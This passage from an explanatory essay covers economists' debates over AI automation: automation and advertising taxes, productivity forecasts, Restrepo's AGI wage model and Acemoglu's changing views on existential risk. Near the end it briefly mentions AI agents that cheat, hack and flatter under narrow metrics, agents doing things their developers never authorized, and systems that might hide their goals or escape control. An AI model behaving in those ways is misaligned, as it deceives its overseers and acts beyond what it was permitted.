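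There is also little direct evidence that tax breaks for equipment reduce total employment. Zwick lists studies of faster deductions in which employment rose or stayed the same. He also cites a study in which firms that bought more equipment because of the tax breaks employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, which fits the theory better.

In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, Watson argues that full expensing only gives investment the same tax treatment as wages, which companies already deduct in full. This is true of the company's own tax bill, but the worker then owes payroll and income tax on the wages, while the investors owe little or nothing on an ordinary return. Watson also argues that more investment eventually raises wages, but the evidence on so-so automation puts this in doubt.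 ITIF (2020) makes a similar argument against an MIT report, predicting that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth.

If Congress won't cut labor taxes enough, the 2020 paper recommends an automation tax as a second-best policy. A tax of about 10 percent would stop firms from automating a task unless the machine cut costs by more than that. In the model it raises employment by 1.1 percent and reduces output by only 0.1 percent, because the machines it prevents were saving very little. (The machine in the table would survive it, since it saves the firm almost 15 percent.)

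Such a tax would be hard to administer. Lawrence Katz, another discussant, asked how officials could tell which investments replace workers, since two programs in the same category of software can have opposite effects. Companies would relabel their purchases, as they already do to qualify for faster deductions, and Zwick predicted "the full employment of accountants". Acemoglu conceded that the tax's practicality needed rethinking. As a fallback, he suggested reducing the subsidy to capital and cutting payroll taxes.

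Newer proposals target things that are easier to tax. *Position* (2026) recommends a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, because auditors can count them. But an AI tool that helps a nurse diagnose patients uses tokens, as does one that replaces the nurse, so this tax would raise money from AI without distinguishing between the two. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates taxes on AI software from taxes on computers and robots because they would affect inequality differently.

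South Korea has come closest to a robot tax by cutting a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an evaluation suggested that the policy might be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

A higher tax on profits would do much less to change what firms choose than a levy on automated jobs. Suppose automating a job earns a firm $12 and keeping the worker earns it $10. A 30 percent profit tax leaves $8.40 and $7, so the firm still automates. A levy of $3 on each automated job leaves $9 and $10, so the firm keeps the worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove that a proportional profit tax doesn't change the amount of excessive automation in their model of competing firms. A profit tax can still pay for benefits or reduce the wealth of AI companies' owners, which matters if the worry is political power.

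### A tax on digital advertising

Acemoglu and Johnson have separately proposed a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They want to make it less profitable to hold people's attention and collect their data, so that companies turn to subscriptions or other ways of earning money.

A tax on advertising revenue can make a company drop a feature that it would keep under a tax on profit. If a feature that keeps users scrolling costs $6 and brings in $10 of advertising, it earns $4. A 50 percent profit tax leaves $2, so the company keeps the feature. A 50 percent revenue tax leaves $5, which doesn't cover the cost, so the company drops it. The revenue tax would equally discourage a better map or search engine that advertising pays for. It is a good policy if most of what advertising supports is harmful, but not if only a small part is.

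The threshold would spare small companies, but nearly all the large ones are American, so other countries that tax them risk U.S. retaliation. Canada had planned to collect a 3 percent tax on large companies' revenue from digital services, including online advertising. It withdrew the tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

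### Ownership of data and expertise

At the Hamilton Project event, Johnson recommended new markets in which people would own their expertise and data. Individual ownership would do little for Ana and Ben, the two similar users whose data reveal each other's secrets, because each would still sell cheaply once the other had sold. If they had to sell together, they would ask for at least 3.5, the full value of their privacy. The platform would pay at most 2, so they would keep their data, which is the better outcome.

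The same logic applies to employees. Acemoglu and colleagues object to companies training AI on their employees' work and then replacing those employees. If a company needs recordings from only ten of its thousand call-center agents, ten will probably agree for a small bonus, and the other 990 gain nothing from owning theirs. A union could bargain for all of them. Acemoglu and colleagues call for "legal frameworks" but don't say whether individuals or groups would hold the rights to this data, or how to separate what workers brought to a job from what they learned there.

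Privacy rules would be a more direct remedy. In *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson call for regulating data collection and strengthening workplace rules against the worst surveillance. Such rules don't require anyone to put a price on data, and they protect people who have no union.

### Slower adoption

If a technology might do irreversible harm, waiting to use it can be worthwhile even when the expected gains are large. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which society gradually learns how dangerous a new technology is while companies decide whether to use it.

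As a simplified example, suppose a technology would bring an industry $10 million a year for ten years. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case adopting it causes an irreversible loss of $300 million. After one year, everyone will know whether it is harmful.

- Adopting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = $20 million on average.
- Waiting a year is worth 0.8 × 90 = $72 million.

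If the industry could switch back quickly and lose only $30 million, adopting now would be worth $74 million, slightly more than waiting. So the case for delay depends on the harm being large and hard to reverse, and on people learning something in the meantime.

In the full model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as fears subside. If the possible damage grows along with the technology's productivity, faster progress can make slower adoption the better choice, because a mistake would do more harm. Companies won't wait long enough on their own if other people bear part of the damage.

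Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to all industries helps but usually isn't enough. For example, a tax high enough to discourage AI in political advertising would be far too high for AI that translates menus. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their preferred policy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

The model gives a reason for caution but can't determine how quickly AI should be adopted, because nobody knows the real probabilities or damages. People also learn about many risks only by using a technology, which favors trying it first where mistakes do little harm over holding it back everywhere.

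Gans has modeled making companies pay for harm after it happens, and finds that this kind of liability often works better than restrictions in advance. It lets regulators use information they didn't have at the start. Liability looks like the better choice for faulty medical software, for example. But it requires a victim who can sue and a company that can pay, and there is neither when people gradually lose privacy or trust in elections.

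### Whether governments can steer

AEI draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that officials lack the detailed, current knowledge needed to pick winning technologies. This objection is strong against grants and public purchasing but weak against a payroll tax cut, which leaves every choice of technology to firms. At the Hamilton Project event, Autor spoke only of steering AI "modestly".

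Clean energy is the favorite precedent of those who support steering AI. Germany began to guarantee high prices for solar power in 2000, other countries added their own subsidies, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2009 and 2019. Governments had changed the direction of a technology without knowing which company or factory would succeed.

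The comparison with solar power makes the case for pro-worker AI look stronger than it is. Germany could pay for each metered unit of solar electricity, but a subsidy for pro-worker software would mostly reward companies that are good at describing their products as pro-worker.

Solar power is also relevant to the objection that rival countries won't follow. Other countries didn't need to share Germany's aims to adopt solar panels, because the panels had become cheap. A good AI tool for nurses might spread in the same way. But several leading German solar manufacturers went bankrupt as production moved to China, so the country that pays to redirect a technology may not get the industry.

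Restrictions and taxes are more exposed to foreign competition. Katz cites a study of French firms by Philippe Aghion and others, which found that automation increased employment only in industries that compete internationally. An American manufacturer that put off automating might lose its customers. Schools and hospitals face much less of this danger, which is another reason to begin there.

Regulation can also protect the largest AI companies if smaller ones can't afford to comply. Requiring payment for training data would probably have this effect. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, enough to have bankrupted most start-ups, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement gave the authors less protection than its size suggests, because the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use.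 A company that buys one copy of each book may therefore owe the authors nothing more.

### Bargaining and experiments

In some cases, unions have obtained more specific rules on AI than legislatures have. After a strike of almost a year, American video game performers ratified a contract in July 2025 that requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, so employers can't replace them with their replicas. This is close to what the economists mean by worker voice and ownership of expertise, but the contract covers a small, well-organized occupation whose members have recognizable voices and faces.

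In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, calling its restrictions too broad.

Acemoglu and colleagues are also working with several small technology companies and nonprofits to develop the assistant for teachers that they proposed. They plan to evaluate it first in a large Indian state, then in Kenya and Nigeria. If the evaluation tracks teachers' pay and hiring as well as pupils' test scores, it could show whether a tool designed to be pro-worker is pro-worker in practice.

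## Whether the argument holds if AI becomes far more capable

Acemoglu and colleagues don't expect machines to take over whole occupations soon. Their prediction that automation with AI will add little to productivity depends on this assumption, and so does their claim that AI would do more good by helping workers than by replacing them. An AI assistant for teachers, for example, is worth building only if schools will still need teachers. The rest of the critique doesn't depend on AI being limited. A few companies could steer a very powerful technology as easily as a weak one, and better software would make surveillance more effective.

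### The forecast of 2024

The prediction of small gains comes from a calculation that Acemoglu circulated in 2024 and published in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about total factor productivity. When one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, productivity rises by roughly the cost saving times that part's share of GDP. If trucking is 5 percent of the economy and its costs fall by 10 percent, productivity rises by 0.5 percent. For AI, Acemoglu multiplied three numbers:

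productivity gain ≈ tasks exposed to AI × share of those profitable to automate × cost saving

= 19.9% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

This is the total gain over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. GDP would rise more, by 1 to 1.5 percent, because firms also invest more when they become more productive.

The 19.9 percent comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 judged which tasks language models could speed up. The 23 percent comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated what share of the work exposed to computer vision would be cost-effective to automate. The 23 percent is the weakest of the three inputs because computer vision has different setup costs from language models. A bakery that wants a camera system to check its loaves has to pay someone to build and train it, while one language model can do thousands of office tasks with little extra setup.

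Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving starts from a 27 percent gain on labor. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) explains that he took this figure from early studies of call-center agents and writing tasks. Because labor is only a little over half of costs, the overall saving falls to 14.4 percent. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because those studies tested easy tasks with clear instructions. In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain as 0.55 percent.

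The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Assumption | Exposed | Profitable | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 forecast | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice as many tasks exposed | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Much larger savings | 19.9% | 23% | 50% | 2.3% |
| All exposed tasks profitable | 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All three changes | 40% | 100% | 50% | 20% |

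Changing any one input would not turn the forecast into a boom. Even if AI did its 4.6 percent of tasks for free, productivity would rise by only about 4.6 percent. But a much better model would probably change all three inputs at once, since it could do more tasks, need less customization and make fewer mistakes for people to fix. The forecast in the last row is thirty times the original.

### Rival estimates

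Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adapts the same framework but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. By that measure, it finds that 40 percent of labor income is exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's share. That change alone gives the 1.3 percent in the table's second row.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reaches a far larger number. It keeps the 19.9 percent, drops the step for profitability, and uses a productivity gain of 175.1 percent, projected from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Multiplying these two figures by a labor share of 57 percent gives about 20 percent over ten years. But the calculation treats a gain in output as a cost saving. Someone who becomes 175 percent more productive does in one hour what used to take 2.75 hours,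 which saves 64 percent of the labor. With that correction, the gain is about 7 percent, or somewhat more if production shifts toward the tasks that became cheaper. If only 23 percent of the exposed tasks are profitable to automate, the gain falls to about 1.7 percent.

On Conversations with Tyler in July 2026, Cowen compared AI to the computer boom of the late 1990s. He told Acemoglu that the boom had raised productivity growth by at least half a percentage point a year, and that he would be shocked if AI did less. That adds up to about 5 percent over ten years. Acemoglu replied that this would be amazing but that he didn't expect it. He said the 1990s boom had followed twenty years of investment.

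Acemoglu conceded that he would now revise his numbers up "a little bit, but not radically." Models had improved faster than he expected in 2024, while the applications that ordinary businesses need had developed more slowly. He thought AI agents might change this if, within two or three years, they helped produce software that small and medium-sized firms could buy off the shelf.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but omits the most important ones, mainly scientific discovery. Acemoglu left it out because he did not expect AI to transform science within ten years. That judgment looks weaker now that models are contributing to scientific and mathematical discoveries, as Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in August 2026. The abilities that produce a mathematical proof could also speed up research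 that raises GDP, even if the proof itself does not.

The best reason to expect slower growth, even with very good AI, is that work AI can't speed up may limit total output. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes research by the economist Charles Jones on how the steps that are hard to improve limit what automation can achieve, in science as well as in production. Suppose AI does half of all work at no cost, while the other half stays as slow and necessary as before. People can move to the remaining half, so output doubles, but then it stops rising. Output rises tenfold if AI does 90 percent of the work, and a hundredfold if it does 99 percent.

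By this arithmetic, most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks. That partly supports Acemoglu, who told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI." But automating half of an economy's work, which is well short of AGI, would double its output, a gain about 150 times as large as the one he forecast. His forecast is small mainly because he expected AI to take over few tasks in ten years.

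### What the productivity figures can tell us

American labor productivity outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, close to the average since the late 1940s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter alone, and at 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The bureau gave no causes, and a single quarter is too noisy to show a trend.

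These figures can't confirm Acemoglu's forecast, because nobody could detect an extra 0.07 percent a year in them. They are somewhat better evidence against a boom that has already begun. A gain of 20 percent spread evenly over ten years would add 1.8 points a year, leaving only 0.3 points of the 2.1 percent for all other sources of growth. But the gains could come later, as they did with computers.

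In the same release, unit labor costs, meaning pay per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, so hourly pay grew by about 2.9 percent while productivity grew by 3.6 percent. Unless businesses also cut their prices, the labor share fell that quarter. The critique predicts this pattern, but it has also appeared in many quarters that had nothing to do with AI.

### Acemoglu's case for slow change

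In a July 2026 essay (translated into Chinese as Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会*, 2026), Acemoglu repeated his 2024 estimate that AI will replace no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years. He reached the figure by multiplying two of his earlier estimates. He expected AI to become able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the economy's work, and businesses to automate about a quarter of those tasks within the ten years. He expected work that needs judgment, social skill or contact with the physical world to take longer to automate, and he doubted that people would let AI take full control of air traffic or psychotherapy.

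He compares AI's spread to that of electricity. New York and London had central power stations by 1881, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. He thinks AI may spread even more slowly, because companies have to divide tasks between people and models and then teach people to work with the models.

Acemoglu also draws on his own experience with speech recognition. In 1997 he developed repetitive strain injuries in both arms and began dictating to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first program to recognize natural continuous speech, which was already almost 95 percent accurate. Its maker was sold in 2000 to a firm that soon went bankrupt, and later owners turned to medical and business customers. Acemoglu says speech recognition on personal computers is now only slightly better than it was in 2000. A recent version has a claimed accuracy of 99 percent, but he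 still has to proofread every message because one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

This explains well why a technology can be impressive long before it is useful, but it also suggests that usefulness may arrive suddenly. If each step of a hundred-step job goes right 99 percent of the time, and nobody catches the errors, the whole job succeeds only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. An employer who had to check everything in the first case might check only a sample in the second. Dragon's troubles were also partly one company's bad luck, whereas more than a billion people already use AI from several competing suppliers.

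### Capability, adoption and jobs in late 2026

Acemoglu has been more accurate about adoption than about capability. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026, dozens of agents working under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic described the project that November in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Such work is hard to classify as a simple cognitive task. Acemoglu himself rejects the idea that models are mere "stochastic parrots".

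Agents do less well when nobody can specify the goal so exactly. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. It reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that one model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that current models still need "a lot of detailed babysitting."

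Physical work is no longer as safe from automation as his forecast implied. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The trial was a proof of concept, and a robot that drops or misplaces 4 percent of parts still needs someone nearby.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Acemoglu said in August that employment in customer service had barely changed. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centers worldwide employed 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The decline is small for one of the occupations most exposed to AI, but it ended more than ten years of growth. Acemoglu calls the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson the main scholar showing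 potential job losses from AI. Brynjolfsson tracks employment with payroll data from ADP and expects much larger productivity gains than Acemoglu does.

In a quotation that the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reprints, Acemoglu calls marketing AI agents as replacements for people "just a losing proposition" and says developers should optimize them to improve human capabilities. This advice is sound for an agent that fails at a tenth of a job, but less convincing for one that does the whole job better and at lower cost.

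### When computing power can do all essential work

Restrepo has worked out what would happen in that case. In *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), he defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or "compute", into every kind of useful work. (He discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) The discussants Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms. For any kind of work,

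amount done = human labor + compute used / α,

where α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labor. A high α means that a machine can do the work only at great expense. Restrepo treats a therapist's human touch this way. He argues that enough compute could make up for its absence, for example with a system that knows the patient perfectly and is always available.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so as the economy expands, it must either do more of this work or pay ever more for it. His examples include energy production, farming, logistics and science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at a fixed amount without holding back the rest of the economy.

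Restrepo proves that if compute keeps growing, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one of these essential tasks, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it became worthwhile to use compute for it too. People and AI therefore would not specialize in separate bottleneck tasks the way two trading countries might specialize in different goods.

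From then on, the value of an hour of human work is the value of the compute it saves:

wage = value of one unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker.

Suppose it takes 1,000 units of compute to replace an hour of an accountant's hardest work, and each unit adds 3 cents of output. The accountant earns $30 an hour. No employer will pay more, because $30 buys the same work from a machine. The table shows what happens in an economy of 100 such workers as compute becomes more plentiful.

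| Compute available per hour | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 units | $6,000 | $3,000 | 50% |
| 900,000 units | $30,000 | $3,000 | 10% |
| 9,900,000 units | $300,000 | $3,000 | 1% |

Wages stay the same while output grows fiftyfold, and labor's share of income approaches zero. The limit on wages also applies to people who do supplementary work, who aren't replaced because they earn less than it would cost to replace them. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation because it isn't important enough, but he only calls this an "intriguing possibility". If all work turned out to be essential, machines would do some of every kind.

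This result is about the long run. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18, so those computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is rough because AI doesn't have to copy the brain operation by operation, but it suggests that compute would have to grow enormously before it far exceeded human labor.

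### Who gains and who loses on the way

In the model, AGI doesn't reduce total wages below their earlier level. If it did, workers could form a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. This argument applies to workers as a group, so many individuals could still lose. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone needed land and energy, its workers would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo answers that wages and the returns to land together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But the returns to land would go to landowners, and many workers own no land.

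The path also depends on what is scarce. If AI can do a task but compute is too expensive, firms automate gradually. Total wages rise, and people have time to move to tasks that are harder to automate. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each advance can displace people at once. Workers who still do essential tasks that machines can't may earn a large premium, but their pay drops overnight when an algorithm can do the last of those tasks. Restrepo calls this second path "jagged" and expects the actual transition to combine the two.

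Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about wages. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires and assume that machines gradually take over the more complex ones. In their model, wages first rise because automation makes the remaining human work more productive, then fall because too many workers compete for the tasks that are left. Early wage growth would therefore be poor evidence about later wages.

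AGI would also affect research. In an extension of Restrepo's model, compute does scientific work as well, and

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β),

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 10 percent a year and β is 2, output grows by 15 percent. That is far faster than any large economy has ever grown for long, though it isn't the infinite explosion that some people predict.

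### What remains of the critique

Such automation is no longer so-so. In the last row of the table above, the economy produces fifty times as much as in the first. A machine may still cost about as much as the worker it competes with, but only because the wage has adjusted to the price of compute. Rent dissipation also matters less. In the formula from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of well-paid jobs, lost rents cancel 86 percent of the savings when machines cut the cost of a task by 30 percent, but only 29 percent when they cut it by 90 percent. The economists could no longer argue that automation hurts workers for little gain, and would have to argue instead about who gets a very large gain.

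The case for pro-worker AI weakens as well. In his July essay, Acemoglu argues that human and artificial intelligence should complement each other because they are so different, much as Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak did at Apple. People learn from a few examples and by trial and error, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data. People remain valuable if they can do the tasks in an occupation that AI can't, but this reason for complementing them disappears if AI can do every task. A tool might raise the accountant's hourly output from $25 to $40, but the wage would still not rise above $30.

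New tasks, the economists' favorite remedy, help workers only as long as machines can't do them. With AGI, machines could do a new task as soon as somebody thought of it, so the remedy would stop working. There might still be good social reasons to keep people in some jobs, such as dignity or a preference for human company, but society would have to pay for those jobs knowingly.

Ownership becomes the central issue. In the last row of the table, compute earns $297,000 an hour. If the 100 workers own it equally, each receives $2,970 on top of a $30 wage. If one person owns it, the other 99 earn only their $30 wage, even though the technology and output are the same. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the income through a universal payment or treating compute as a public resource, like land. His model assumes perfectly competitive markets, and the labor share still goes to zero, so Cowen's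 point that open-source models keep the market competitive would do little to reassure workers who own no compute.

Governments would need new sources of money if labor's share of national income fell sharply. American taxes on labor take about a quarter of pay, and labor receives 52 percent of national income, so these taxes raise roughly 13 percent of national income. If the labor share were 10 percent, the same tax rate would raise less than 3 percent. Equalizing the tax rates on labor and capital, which Acemoglu and colleagues recommend, would then be far too small a reform.

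Workers would also lose most of their power to demand such changes. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed," so a strike would barely hurt the owners of compute. Voters and courts could still act, if people keep control of such systems at all, but they would face much richer opponents and lack the leverage that unions had in the twentieth century. It would be safer to settle who owns and controls compute while employers still need workers.

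The table applies the critique's premises to three cases. In the first, machines take over about 5 percent of today's work. In the second, they do most office work but people remain essential, and in the third they can do everything essential.

| Premise | Limited automation | Strong automation | Near-total automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose technology's direction | Holds | Holds, with less time to correct mistakes | Holds, but the main choices are about ownership and control |
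| Powerful people make the choice | Plausible | More is at stake for them | Stronger, unless many people own compute |
| They favor automation, data collection and AGI | Partly documented | More likely, as replacing workers pays better | Automation has largely happened |
| Productivity gains are weak | Likely | Unlikely | False |
| Inequality rises | Through lost jobs and rents | Sudden losses for some, premiums for others | Depends on who owns compute |
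| Surveillance grows | Already possible | Cheaper and more effective | Less need to monitor workers, but not citizens |
| Democracy weakens | Uncertain | Serious risk if many lose their jobs quickly | Serious risk if few own compute |
| Countervailing power and policy can change course | Possible but slow | Possible while strikes still hurt | Depends on voters and courts, with little help from strikes |

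## How these economists treat the talk of existential risk

Owning all the compute would do a company little good if its machines stopped following instructions. Many AI safety researchers think this could happen, and some of them expect it to end in human extinction. Acemoglu has criticized such warnings for years, but he has made at least four different claims about them:

- Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is unlikely soon.
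- Talk about it distracts people from the harm AI does now.
- Such talk serves the AI industry.
- Misaligned AI, which acts against the goals people set for it, is a real problem, but it has a different cause.

The claim that superintelligence is far off and the claim that warnings about it distract from present harms need separate evidence. Even if superintelligence is a century away, warnings about it might not weaken the fight against workplace surveillance.

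Acemoglu made the first two claims in a Washington Post article, *The AI we should fear is already here* (2021). He added the third in August 2024, in an article for the opinion service Project Syndicate that Oman Observer also ran as *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). By April 2026 he was milder. He told the comedian Jon Stewart in an interview that warnings of killer robots were "a useful corrective" to ten years of admiring coverage of tech executives (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He made the fourth claim in the fall of 2026, and *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) explains it at length.

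| Date | Is superintelligence near? | Does the talk distract? | Does it serve the industry? | Is misalignment a real problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | No, AI can't truly reason | Yes | – | Dismissed along with superintelligence |
| August 2024 | AGI "seems highly unlikely" | Yes | Yes, it attracts talent and money | Less pressing than who controls AI |
| April 2026 | Not soon, but very fast progress is possible | It misses the main question | Companies use the race for AGI to demand a free hand | – |
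| October 2026 | No sign that well-trained, monitored models will escape control | Both problems matter | – | Yes, and it is urgent |

### The 2021 article and Scott Alexander's reply

In 2021 Acemoglu told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence." He wanted them to fear the AI that already existed, which he said was displacing workers, helping employers and the Chinese state monitor people, influencing bail and sentencing decisions, and damaging public debate through social media. He thought this AI was nowhere near general intelligence and not even very good at recognizing faces or understanding language.

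The blogger Scott Alexander replied about a week later in an Astral Codex Ten post, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He objected that present harm doesn't show that future harm is unreal, just as climate change's contribution to wildfires today is no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100. He also complained that Acemoglu had dismissed the fear of superintelligence without giving an argument against it.

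Alexander is right about the logic but slightly unfair to the article. Acemoglu did give a reason to think superintelligence was remote, namely that nearly all recent progress had been on narrow tasks. That reason became less convincing when ChatGPT came out sixteen months later.

One could also read the article as arguing that people have limited time and should spend it on harms they can already see. But setting priorities requires comparing how likely, how large and how preventable the harms are, and Acemoglu didn't attempt this. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as human extinction. Such figures are guesses, but anyone who takes them even somewhat seriously can't put bail algorithms first merely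 because those algorithms exist today.

The harm to jobs was also less visible in 2021 than Acemoglu suggested. He cited his own research with Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Restrepo, in which firms that increased their use of AI by 1 percent cut hiring by about 1 percent. Alexander found that the paper reported no discernible effect on employment or wages in whole occupations or industries. So part of what Acemoglu described as a current danger was also a forecast.

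Alexander also argued that superintelligence is a different kind of problem from the misuse of technology. People have always misused technology, and electricity also helps police states by powering their cameras and electric fences. A superintelligent machine would be a new kind of actor, and its makers would have only partial control over its ethics.

He also thought the two camps could help each other. Research that explains how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might later help people find out whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) links the two camps' concerns more directly by arguing that the social and political harm AI does now can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of information would probably handle a deadly pandemic badly.

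Acemoglu is as alarmed about AI as many safety advocates, but for a different reason. In another Project Syndicate article, which MIT News summarizes, he called AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced." He wrote that the main risk is that AI will weaken our ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge, rather than that machines will rule us.

### Who controls AI just before AGI

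Acemoglu's 2024 article contains a better argument than the one from 2021. He supposes that somebody will invent AGI in 2040 and that AI systems won't act on their own before then. In 2039 these systems would already be extremely capable, and they would be controlled by some person, government or company, which Acemoglu calls Corporation X.

Corporation X could use its AI to destroy democracy deliberately, or it could do so by accident, for example by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to function. Guardrails inside the AI wouldn't stop the company, which could use its own technology however it liked. A rival wouldn't necessarily help, since competition might make both companies more ruthless. Acemoglu concluded that "we will not be safe" even if researchers solve AGI alignment, and that countries need much stronger institutions to control technology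 companies and governments.

Alignment is not enough, because an AI that perfectly obeyed Corporation X would make the company more dangerous. Acemoglu correctly pointed out that no safety research could have prevented a driver from using a car as a weapon at the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017. But alignment may still be necessary, just as cars still need brakes.

The argument also assumes that AI stops being a tool and starts acting on its own on a particular day. Acemoglu allowed that this could happen before AGI, in which case he would count from that earlier day. But AI agents have become more independent gradually. They can already do things their developers never authorized, although people still decide what to use them for. Societies may therefore have to deal with reckless owners and unreliable machines at the same time.

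### Whether the warnings serve the industry

In 2024 Acemoglu attributed interest in superintelligence partly to hype. He wrote that the more people discuss what a superintelligent machine might do, the more they will believe that AGI is imminent, and that investors then put money into AI companies and executives "get another free pass." He told Stewart that companies also present AGI as a race in which the United States must beat China or become its vassal. He compared this to the wartime conditions under which scientists supported building the atomic bomb.

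But executives who say that America must win the AGI race are asking for fewer restrictions, while researchers who expect AGI to kill everyone generally want more. Evidence that companies exploit the race therefore doesn't show that warnings of extinction help those companies.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a stronger version of the accusation. He argues that talk of existential risk diverts money and political attention, lets the largest companies pose as the only credible experts on safety, and persuades the public to accept present harms in exchange for avoiding an apocalypse. He calls these consequences observable but offers no figures on funding and no example of a law that changed because of such talk.

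*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests such accusations by asking whether each supposed effect occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it drew attention away from current harms. The claim about investment is weak on the second question. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it would have both attracted investors and frightened safety researchers. More investment also wouldn't necessarily draw attention away from current harms, since a company with more money could spend more on them too.

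Autor and Acemoglu disagreed in front of Stewart about the executives' motives. Autor said most of them don't mean to do harm. He thought Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was sincerely raising the alarm and would be very interested if somebody showed him how to make pro-worker AI. Acemoglu answered, "No, they're not interested." His reason was that people in the industry earn respect by getting closer to AGI.

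In the fall of 2026, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined calls to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Acemoglu presents this as a response to bad press. Their support for a slower pace is hard to explain as a way to attract investors, although it could protect companies already ahead.

People's motives for talking about existential risk don't show how large the risk is. A smoke alarm company profits when people talk about fires, but we can't infer from that how many houses will burn down.

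### Autor's and Johnson's own worries

Autor told Stewart's listeners not to take him or Acemoglu too seriously on the future of AI, because neither is an expert on it. He was more definite about power, calling AI "God's gift to authoritarians" because it is so useful for monitoring people and centralized control. Tangermann reports in *MIT Economist Warns AI Is Poised to Turn Economy Into "Mad Max"* that Autor's worst case for the economy is a "Mad Max" scenario, in which the world is very wealthy but most people compete to sell cheap, interchangeable labor.

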